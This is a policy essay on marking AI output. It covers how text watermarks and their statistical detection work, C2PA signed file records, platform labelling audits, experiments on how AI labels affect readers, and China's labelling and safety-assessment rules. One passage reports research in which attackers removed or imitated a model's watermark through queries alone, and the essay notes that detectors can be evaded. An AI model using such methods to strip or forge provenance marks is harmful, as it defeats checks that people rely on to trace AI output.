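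The test is much more reliable on longer texts. If the same 65% of words are favoured in a 60-word answer, the count is 39 and z is only about 2.3, which about 1 in 100 unmarked texts would reach by chance. At 800 words, z is about 8.5 and a false alarm is extremely unlikely. These figures assume that each word is a separate trial. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each one only once.

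In much of a text, the model also has no real choice of word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't influence the choice. The same is true in many places in computer code. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* shows a paragraph of 55 words in which only about eight could have been replaced by a similar word. At that rate, a 200-word text has about 29 usable choices. Even if the model picked a favoured word every time it had a choice, the expected total would be about 115, and z would be about 2. A text of 1,000 words would reach about 4.6. One paragraph can't establish how often words could be replaced in ordinary writing, but it suggests that 65% is a generous assumption for factual prose.

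### The method Claude uses

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Unlike the simple method, SynthID-Text as Google deployed it is designed to leave the model's odds unchanged and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is the same for the players, but someone who knows pi can later work out where the moves came from.

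The method works like a knockout tournament. In its smallest form, the software draws two candidate words using the model's normal probabilities. It then uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score, which is in effect a coin toss. The software picks the word with the higher score, or picks at random if the scores are equal.

Suppose the model would write "grey" 60% of the time and "overcast" 40%. Two draws both produce "grey" 36% of the time and both produce "overcast" 16% of the time. In the other 48%, they produce one of each, and the word with the higher score is chosen. Each word has the higher score equally often, so each gains 24 percentage points, and the overall rates remain 60% and 40%. The real system uses more candidates and several rounds. To test a text, the detector recalculates its words' scores and checks whether their average is higher than expected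 by chance.

Writers objected most angrily to the watermark's effect on word choice. Gruber argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and that a watermark must make text worse because it sometimes promotes a worse word over the model's best one. 404 Media similarly objected to the idea that a company can swap synonyms without affecting a sentence's meaning. The argument applies better to the simple method than to Claude's, because Claude would choose at random among plausible words even without a watermark, so a user was never guaranteed the best one.

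The experimental evidence also supports Anthropic. Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Gruber replied that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but in a separate controlled study, raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) adds that, for some recent methods, there is a mathematical proof that nobody without knowledge of the watermark can tell marked text from unmarked text.

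This evidence does not refute Gruber's other complaint. Claude marks longer answers even in a private conversation that nobody else will read, where the mark does not benefit the user. Whether that is a serious burden depends more on what other people can later do with the mark than on the quality of the prose.

### Human writing with a mark, AI writing without a label

The AI Act exempts systems from the marking duty when they only assist with standard editing. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, argued that Anthropic was marking the kind of editing the law exempts, because a watermark built into the model cannot distinguish a full draft from a corrected comma. According to a Forbes report quoted by Slashdot, other users feared that AI-assisted writing would carry a permanent "scarlet letter".

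Anthropic answered the next day that the watermark affects only words that Claude chooses. When Claude corrects an essay's grammar and copies out the rest, it chooses very few of the words. If it picks 20 words in a 500-word essay and 13 of them are favoured, about 240 of the other 480 will also be favoured by chance. The total is then 253 and z is about 0.3, which no sensible detector would flag. If Claude instead rewrites 300 of the 500 words and 65% of those are favoured, the total is about 295 and z rises to 4. That result looks much like the one for a text Claude wrote from nothing, even though a person may have supplied every idea in the essay.

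So the complaint about proofreading is mostly wrong for light corrections, but right for heavier editing and for translation, where Claude chooses every word. The exemption covers translations, but Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the mark. Someone who writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it will publish marked text, even though the law did not require the mark.

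The other half of Stan's contrast concerns readers. Under the exemption for edited text, a newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written article without a visible label, though Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, stresses that the human review must be genuine and documented. AI-written novels need no label at all. But Stan's title conflates hidden marks with visible labels. The proofread email gets at most a hidden pattern, with no notice to its recipient, and the newspaper article may well contain the same pattern.

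Each rule makes sense on its own. The marking rule concerns how the words were made, and the labelling rule concerns whether a person takes responsibility for them. But an outsider who gets a positive result may treat it as evidence of something the author should have disclosed. The editor can point to an express exemption, while a student or freelance writer depends on whatever policy the university or client has.

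### False accusations and access to the detector

Anthropic says a positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some stage, but doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A negative result is even less informative, and nobody can use it to certify that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short, it may come from another company's model, or someone may have rewritten it thoroughly, which weakens the watermark. On six of the older models, the watermark may also be unreliable under some settings.

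People can misread a detector's result even when the detector works as designed. Susser and colleagues explain that the result is a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, not the probability that the author is innocent. Suppose a university tests 10,000 exam answers of 60 words each, of which Claude wrote 100, and flags every answer with at least 39 favoured words. It will wrongly flag about 99 of the 9,900 human answers. It will also catch only about half of the marked answers, because 39 is the average for a marked answer in this example. About two in three of the students it accuses will therefore have done nothing wrong. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer students but miss more of Claude's answers.

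Watermark detectors still have a clear advantage over software that looks for phrases typical of AI. Such software has no key, so it must judge style, and a person may write in the same style. A watermark key sorts words without regard to how educated or foreign they sound, so false alarms should be spread fairly evenly among writers. Correct detections may still fall more often on people who write in a second language, because they are more likely to use Claude for translation or heavy editing, and the mark will then appear in work whose ideas are entirely their own. OpenAI's worry about stigma therefore remains even if the detector makes no mistakes.

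Access to the detector is also unequal. In early December Anthropic's text detector was in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups could apply for access, as could certain companies that must check their own output, but ordinary writers could not. A university may therefore be able to test a student's essay while the student cannot repeat the test or check the university's interpretation. Holland & Hart, a law firm, expects that courts and opposing lawyers may one day test legal filings, although a mark does not show who did the research or exercised legal judgement.

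There are technical reasons for restricting access. Susser and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a detector becomes less effective as more people use it, because users learn to evade it. Releasing the key would also make forgery easy, since with most current methods anyone who has the key can produce marked text. Even a service that keeps the key secret reveals some information through its answers.

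Forgery makes false accusations more serious. Search Engine Journal describes ETH Zurich research, presented in 2024, in which attackers who could only send requests to a watermarked model learned enough to remove or imitate its mark, with an average success rate above 80%. The researchers did not test Claude, but their result is a good reason not to treat a mark as proof, since someone could plant one in another person's text.

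A reasonable compromise would give anyone who faces a penalty the right to see the score, the length of the text and the threshold, and to have an independent body repeat the test so that the key could stay secret. It would also help if schools and employers had to find other evidence before acting. Neither safeguard requires changing the watermark.

### Signed records for images and other files

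Claude uses a different kind of mark for files, attaching provenance data under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit as a manifest, a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Adobe's editing software and several image generators attach such records, as do some cameras, beginning with a Leica in October 2023.

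The tool that makes an image calculates a digital fingerprint of it, a short string that changes if the image does. It puts the fingerprint and statements about the image into the manifest, then signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key. A certificate links that key to the company. To check the image, a viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and verifies the signature. If somebody has altered the image without recording the edit, the fingerprints no longer match.

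Unlike a text watermark check, this check does not depend on probabilities, and its method need not be secret. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a free tool, open to anyone, that runs in the user's browser and reads the file's record without uploading the file. People can therefore check a suspected Claude image far more easily than a suspected Claude paragraph.

Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads to websites strip the manifest from an image, often when no one means to hide anything. A missing manifest is therefore not evidence of anything, though a valid one is good evidence about a file's history.

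Even an intact record cannot prove that what an image shows is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. A camera could correctly sign a recording of an actor impersonating the mayor, and the video would still deceive people. This limit helps free expression, because a company can run the system without deciding whether anyone is telling the truth.

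The danger would come from treating unsigned files as suspect. Susser and colleagues observe that a platform would have to do this to discourage people from removing records, and that the system would then have to cover all content, including photographs taken by humans. A witness with an old phone, or a photographer who removes data for safety, would be at a disadvantage compared with a company that signs everything.

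### What platforms do with the marks

A mark on a file helps the public only if platforms keep it, read it and show people the result. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on the same five platforms. The results were again inconsistent, though LinkedIn and Pinterest did best. Both audits took place before the EU's marking duty began, so they do not measure compliance with it. The testers also chose the material, so the failure rate for everything people post could be higher or lower. But these platforms had all promised to label AI content, and a miss rate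 of two in three is too high to blame on a few unusual files.

One reason for the failures is that AI companies record the use of AI in different parts of a file, and a platform may not check the right one. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news organisations, looked at the March results and found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had recorded the use of AI in a standard photo metadata field, which the other platforms apparently did not read. OpenAI and Google used C2PA records instead.

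Files also differ in the marks they carry before upload. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers examined the marks in each test file, uploaded the files to four platforms, and checked for labels after 24 hours. Images from OpenAI and Runway had both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark, whereas an image from Grok and a video from Adobe had the record but no SynthID watermark. If a platform discards the metadata, it may find no marks left to read in the Grok and Adobe files. This supports the EU code's demand for two layers of marking on most files.

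Public detectors are not yet consistently available or reliable. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

Wrong labels are a problem for speakers as well. Meta changed its labelling policy in 2024 after photographers complained that the company labelled real images with minor AI retouching as if AI had made them entirely. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that nine platforms rely on marks embedded in files but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal when a platform labels human work as AI-made. More reliable marks would reduce both missed and wrong labels, but platforms would still need to give people a way to correct a wrong label on a genuine photograph.

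### Anonymity

According to Anthropic, neither Claude's watermark nor its file records contain information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. Police who test an anonymous pamphlet could learn that Claude was probably involved, but not who asked for it. But they would know which company's records to legally demand, so the user's anonymity depends partly on what the company keeps.

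Other designs would be much worse for anonymous speakers. Susser and colleagues warn that images and video have room for a watermark that identifies the account behind them. Text has far less room, which gives writers some technical protection. Susser and colleagues also suspect that the value of marks for surveillance could give companies the economic reason to adopt them widely.

Some people consider traceability an advantage. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding user-identifying information in AI-made content so that investigators can trace it if someone uses it to cause harm. This could help them find someone who makes sexual deepfakes of a colleague. But every image, including a dissident's cartoon of a president, would have to carry the identifier, because no one would know in advance which images would cause harm. A law meant only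 to tell viewers that AI made something does not need the user's identity, and would overreach by requiring it.

Fábrega and colleagues found that a Utah law already requires disclosures to name the content's first author and the people or organisations that later changed it. Three of the seven enacted laws in their study require information about who made the content or when. Privacy hardly features in the documents they read.

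### Where laws demand more than marks can do

The 49 American and European documents in that study predate the EU's labelling code, and they include several requirements that no watermark can meet. Every bill that puts the duty on AI providers requires a mark on all output. But a chatbot asked for a single vowel has only five possible answers, which leaves no room for a hidden pattern. Technical definitions require a mark only when enough different outputs are possible. The EU code partly addresses this problem by exempting very short text.

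Another problem is that text watermarks can usually hold only a few bits of information, while some laws also require the name of the tool and the date and time. Metadata can hold all of this but is easy to lose, so legislators cannot currently get a mark on text that is both detailed and permanent.

Ten of the 43 bills and laws in the study refer to how well marks withstand removal, but none covers any other technical property. A mark that survives more kinds of editing may distort the content more, and one that survives cropping may not survive compression. More seriously, the bills omit forgery and false alarms, which determine whether a mark can fairly count as evidence against someone. Only two of the 14 bills that require a hidden mark mention how anyone would detect it, so a watermark that nobody could find would satisfy the literal wording of the other 12.

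Seven bills prohibit people from removing marks. Ordinary image compression can remove a watermark, so such a ban could criminalise people who only resize a photograph. It could also deter researchers who need to test how well marks survive. Only one bill, from Ohio, requires intent to conceal that the content came from AI. Gruber raised a similar objection to the EU code, which requires providers to forbid users to remove marks. In text, the word choices are the mark, so a literal reading would forbid users to rephrase what Claude wrote. A ban limited to deliberate deception would serve the same purpose with much less risk to ordinary editing.

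Openly released models are even harder to watermark reliably because anyone can run and modify them. Fábrega and colleagues say every watermark they know of for such models is trivial to remove. Most marked text will therefore come from honest users of commercial products, since a determined deceiver can choose a tool that doesn't add a watermark. This weakens the case for heavy penalties on individuals, but watermarks still have some use because most people use the tools that are easiest to get.

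### Measuring the whole instead of judging each text

Susser and colleagues accept that a watermark is often too weak to settle whether a particular essay or song came from AI, but argue that watermarks can show how much AI content a whole collection contains. They compare this with testing a city's wastewater for a disease, which shows how far the disease has spread without diagnosing any individual.

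The arithmetic supports them. In the earlier example, individual accusations went badly wrong at a university with 10,000 answers of 60 words each. If human answers there average 50% favoured words, marked answers average 65%, and the whole collection averages 53%, then the marked share is (53 − 50)/(65 − 50), or 20%. Because the estimate draws on 600,000 words, its random error is only about one percentage point either way. The university would know that a fifth of the answers probably came from Claude, though not which ones, and could respond by changing the exam.

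The estimate depends on knowing how strongly the model marks its text, and it misses output from tools that use another key or no watermark. It also requires access to a representative collection, which usually belongs to a platform that may not want to publish the result. Susser and colleagues consider a music streaming service and a site for scientific preprints as possible users, partly because both have their own reasons to measure how much AI material they receive.

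The approach is attractive for free expression because nobody needs to label, remove or punish an individual work. But it cannot help a voter who wants to know whether the video of the mayor is real, and it would not satisfy the AI Act's marking duty. The same detector can also be used on individual works, so a university that obtains it to count AI-written essays could soon use it against particular students, unless the terms of access forbid that.

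## Experiments on what AI labels do to readers

A visible label adds words that the speaker may not want, so a government that requires such labels should be able to show that they do some good. Researchers have tested this mainly in survey experiments that randomly assign people to see the same content with or without a label. Whether labels do any good depends a good deal on what they are supposed to achieve.

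Many of these studies report their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. A fall of 0.14 SD moves an average participant from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.27 SD to about the 39th. Most effects below are in this range or smaller.

### Misleading images and videos

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had exposed as misleading. Labels of various kinds lowered belief in the post's claim by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (SD) in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second. The plain label "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 SD in the first, and did not significantly change how willing people were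 to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. Participants only reported what they would do. Some said they had missed the label at first glance, so the effect could easily be smaller in a crowded feed.

Label size seems to matter. The Dais' *Human or AI* reports an experiment with Canadians on a mock version of Facebook. Small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, and full-screen labels worked best. This is awkward for legislators, because full-screen labels also interrupt the speaker most.

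People can also notice a warning, believe it and still rely on the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86% of participants judged him guilty because of the video. A warning that this particular video was a deepfake cut the share to 47%, compared with 10% among people who watched a version with the confession covered by noise. In another experiment, which used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the share fell similarly, from 88% to 56%. Half of the warned participants who accepted that the influencer's video was fake still relied on it.

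The groups in these two experiments had only 34 to 60 people each. The whole story was also fictional, so some participants may have treated the fake video as a clue to the plot. With those reservations, a label on the video of the mayor promising to close a hospital would probably reduce the damage considerably but not eliminate it.

### "Made with AI" or "may mislead"

Platforms can label an image by the process that produced it ("made with AI") or by the harm it might do ("may mislead"). The choice matters for free expression because only a harm label requires somebody to judge the content. If harm labels worked far better than process labels, there would be a case for accepting that judgement.

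The evidence for a large advantage is limited. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 SD, significantly more than "AI-generated" did. "False" lowered it by 0.23 SD, but the difference from "AI-generated" was not significant. The second experiment separately varied whether a label disclosed AI and whether it warned that the image could mislead people. Disclosing AI lowered belief by 0.18 SD on average, and the warning lowered it by 0.14 SD. A label with both messages lowered belief by 0.34 SD, with no sign that either message strengthened the other's effect.

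In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan repeated the comparison in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw twelve posts, half of them with AI images, and judged whether the events shown had really happened. The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by 0.27 SD and the "Misleading" label by 0.28 SD. The small print of the "Misleading" label also disclosed the use of AI, so the experiment tested whether a warning adds anything to disclosure, and found that it did not. The participants were young, skilled internet users, so the result may not hold for older users.

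Harm labels may do more to slow the spread of a post. In the first American experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI reduced people's stated willingness to share. That could justify a platform or fact-checker adding such a warning to a post it has examined, but hardly a law requiring officials to decide which posts are misleading. Plainly stating a post's origin achieves much of the same effect on belief.

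### Written arguments

Labels do much less to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a text by OpenAI's GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

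The texts raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by an estimated 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have reduced the texts' effect, but probably by less than a fifth. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the text was or whether they would share it. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so distrust of the label does not explain the result.

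In this experiment, the researchers corrected factual errors in the texts and picked issues on which few people hold firm views. They also described the AI as an "expert", which no labelling law is likely to require. The result is therefore weak evidence about lies or about a plain "AI-generated" notice.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a plainer label on a better sample, 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income in the style of a BBC page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general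 worry about misinformation.

Perceived accuracy fell much less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Only about half of those asked had heard much about the technology in mid-2024, so the drop may be smaller now. The study covered one topic and one reading, and people may have been reacting partly to the name ChatGPT.

These two experiments provide little evidence that labels will protect voters from AI-written persuasion. Clark and Lewandowsky cite another study in which warnings did not significantly change the effect of political messages tailored to individual readers. These findings matter for laws that combine safety and information rules, because a developer that must control the risk of mass manipulation under the EU's code could not show that it had done so merely by pointing to labels on the messages.

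### True posts and unlabelled false ones

Wittenberg and colleagues showed people only misleading images, so they could not test how a label affects a true post. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, with 1,354 social media users in the United States and the EU. They judged true and false claims, some illustrated with AI images and some with ordinary photographs. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

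Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, the posts they are meant for. People rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, participants who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The usual statistical measure of that ability, on which guessing scores zero, fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

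People apparently judged the claim by the label, although the label concerned only the image. The test was somewhat artificial, because the researchers created the true posts with AI images by rewriting the captions of false ones. But labels have the same effect on text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found with 4,976 British and American participants that the label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. Readers assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without human help. In another experiment, with more than 400 people, The Debrief reports that labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. The increased credibility of false posts conflicts with most other results, so it needs to be replicated before anyone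 relies on it.

The extra belief in false posts without labels resembles the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues described in 2020. When fact-checkers' warnings appeared on some false headlines, readers were more likely to believe the headlines without warnings, presumably because they assumed that someone had checked those. The rise in belief for each unmarked headline was about a third of the fall for each marked one. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a weaker effect for AI images. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.019 points more authentic on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the 0.091-point fall for labelled images.

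Those figures allow a rough estimate of when partial labelling does more harm than good. If a feed contains 100 AI fakes and the platform labels 33 of them, as in Indicator's 2025 audit, belief in the labelled fakes falls by a total of 33 × 0.091, or 3.0 points, while belief in the other 67 rises by 67 × 0.019, or 1.3 points. Total belief in the fakes therefore falls, and would do so as long as the platform labelled more than about 17% of them.

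The result changes if the feed also contains 200 old photographs with false captions, which an AI label never covers. Belief in those photographs would rise by 3.8 points, enough to raise total belief in false posts. This assumes that the effect is the same for every kind of image and at every rate of labelling, which nobody has established. In the German data, the gain was clearest for genuine news photographs, where more trust is a benefit, and Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. Still, the estimate suggests that a labelling law could fail to reduce belief in false posts even if every label were correct.

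Wrong labels do further harm. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at faces. These responses did not differ clearly between AI-made and real faces, but did change with the label. Viewers who cannot check a label against the picture have little reason to reject a wrong one. In the bribery experiment, a false deepfake warning on the real recording cut the share of participants who judged the official guilty based on the recording from 90% to 66%. In the influencer experiment, the corresponding share fell only from 83% to 79%.

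Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist made viewers of the real bribery recording less sure of the official's guilt, but it did not make them significantly more likely to think the recording was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, which would benefit a politician caught in a genuine recording.

### The penalty for honest disclosure

Labels can also reduce engagement with a speaker's posts. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) analysed engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced its disclosure policy, and ran experiments to test the cause. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a summary of the research, reports a sample of about a million posts and a 7% to 8% drop in likes. Labels were not randomly assigned on TikTok, so labelled posts may have differed in other ways, but the experiments also suggest that labels reduce engagement.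 Viewers felt less connected to the creators of labelled posts and thought they had made less effort. The effect was smaller when creators signalled how much work they had done.

The effect of a label also depends on how much AI use it discloses. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes experiments in which identical posts drew less engagement when labelled AI-generated, but the loss was significantly smaller when they were labelled AI-enhanced. This supports the EU's separate icons for generated and modified content. Under a single label for both, a photographer who had used AI only to remove a lamp post would lose as much engagement as someone who had generated the whole image.

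*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, even among people who already suspected it. Someone who intends to deceive can avoid that loss of trust by leaving the label off. The paper also describes a study of 14,419 self-published novels. Books in which software detected substantial AI text had taken top sales positions, and none disclosed it. The software may have misjudged some titles, but writers clearly have a reason not to disclose AI use. A law that relies on self-disclosure will therefore tend to burden honest speakers most, unless platforms can detect undisclosed AI content from machine-readable marks.

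### What kind of duty the evidence supports

The evidence reasonably supports a duty to label realistic images, audio and video that appear to show real events. Most of it comes from images, with a little from video, and it shows that labels modestly reduce false belief. For seriously harmful content, such as a fabricated confession, a label alone is not enough, and the victim may also need a correction or removal.

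Requiring visible labels on all AI-assisted content is much harder to defend as protection against deception, because it would lower trust in accurate work and reduce its audience without making people noticeably harder to persuade. For text, the EU's exemption for articles that a human has reviewed and taken responsibility for fits the findings better than a universal label.

Supporters of a broad duty can reply that people have a right to know what they are looking at, whether or not the knowledge changes their beliefs. A reader may want to support human illustrators or may dislike spending time on machine-made pictures. Experiments that measure only belief cannot refute this argument. Gallegos and colleagues note that disclosure can help people decide what to read. Of the participants who saw labels in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms and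 13.5% did not. Americans also rated "AI-generated" 0.65 SD more helpful than "Misleading" for understanding how an image was made, which suggests that labels serve this purpose fairly well.

A right to know how something was made supports a label only if people understand the label as describing how it was made. If readers take "AI-generated" to mean "probably untrue", the label misleads them about an accurate article. The interest in knowing is strong when a picture serves as evidence of an event and weaker when the content is an obvious joke. American judges have found that a compulsory label can ruin satire. For a film or a cartoon, a notice in the credits or one tap away would satisfy most curiosity and burden the maker much less than a prominent label. Legislators who rely on the right to know should require neutral wording, test whether readers understand it, and reserve prominent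 labels for content that people could mistake for a record of real events.

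## China's single system of safety assessment, labelling and content control

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) enforces AI labels and also decides which AI services may open to the public and what content they may produce. Before launching a chatbot, a company must show the CAC that it labels the chatbot's output and that the answers are politically acceptable.

### How the rules fit together

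China's government has planned a comprehensive AI law since 2023 but had not enacted it by October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Instead, the CAC has issued a series of regulations, usually with other ministries, and each builds on the earlier ones.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), known in English as the deep synthesis provisions, took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means technology that generates or alters text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The aims listed in the first article include promoting "core socialist values" and protecting national security and citizens' rights. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), companies' main duties are to verify users' identities, obtain consent before editing a person's face or voice, and prominently label content that could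 mislead the public.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), followed in August of that year. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a university that builds a model only for research is exempt. Providers must undergo a security assessment before release and keep their output consistent with core socialist values.

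Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file with the CAC's local offices. That description could cover almost any popular chatbot. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed this filing by the end of 2025, and 435 applications had registered, most of them built on models already filed. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 more services in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert also lists another 72 in March and April. Companies must file before launch, so filing works much like a licence. The EU's AI Office has no such power to approve a model in advance.

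The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Under Article 12, in the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a company that files its algorithm or undergoes a safety assessment must also submit materials on how it labels content.

### What the labelling rules require

Providers must put a visible label on content that could confuse or mislead the public, and keep that label in any file a user downloads. They must also put a hidden mark in the metadata of every generated file.

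The Standardization Administration of China's mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), sets out the details. A visible label on a picture or video must state that AI generated or synthesised the content. Its letters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. A video must show the label from its opening frame for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI" (short, long, short, short), though few listeners are likely to recognise the code.

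The metadata must contain the provider's name or code and a unique number for the content, but watermarks are optional. In a question-and-answer text translated in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the CAC explained that hidden marks in text and watermarks in media files were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. China therefore relies on metadata, which is lost when someone takes a screenshot of the content.

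Platforms must check each upload and add a visible label that reflects how strong the evidence is. They must also record the result in the file, along with their name or code and a second content number.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-made | The content is AI-generated | 1 (confirmed) |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 (possible) |
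| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 (suspected) |

Separate wording for each level of evidence is more accurate than a single label, because viewers can see that "suspected" means the evidence is weaker. But the platform must still publish its suspicion, and none of the measures' 14 articles gives the person who posted the content a way to contest it.

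App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Nobody may "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. Most of the American bills against removing marks do not limit the ban to malicious acts. The measures set no penalties of their own and refer to other laws.

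A user can ask the provider for a copy without a visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it later, but must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months. The hidden metadata must stay in the file, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026), an Oxford China Policy Lab review of the measures' first ten months.

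### One assessment for privacy and politics

The national safety standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. It developed from a 2024 technical document. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says that document supports the security assessment in the interim measures. The standard, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks in five groups.

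| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, spreading "false and harmful information" | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
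| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate medical information | 20 |

The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and updates them every month. Assessors check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions by hand, then check answers to at least 1,000 with software. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

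In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions the company has classed as forbidden, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Each sample contains at least 300 questions. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The chatbot has to discuss Chinese history without harming the national image. This restricts expression more than a list of banned subjects would, because it also shapes the answers users receive.

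The political requirements also apply to training. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy". The suggested method also includes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under core socialist values. The same standard requires checks for hidden backdoors in the model, consent for the use of personal information and regular security audits of code, all of which would be acceptable in most countries.

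The assessment of the model's output combines the two aims most fully. It gives a single verdict on the 90% pass rate, the refusal tests and whether labels on generated images and videos meet the rules. A service that protects privacy and labels everything correctly therefore fails if it refuses too few forbidden political questions.

The combined score also does not show which risks a model handled badly. Fifty questions on one risk make up only 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could fail every question about inciting subversion, or mishandle all 20 about privacy, and still score above 90%. A foreign regulator who learned that a Chinese model had scored 92% would know very little about its safety in the ordinary sense. The list of risks also does not mention help with biological weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks or loss of human control, which are central to the EU's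 code for advanced models.

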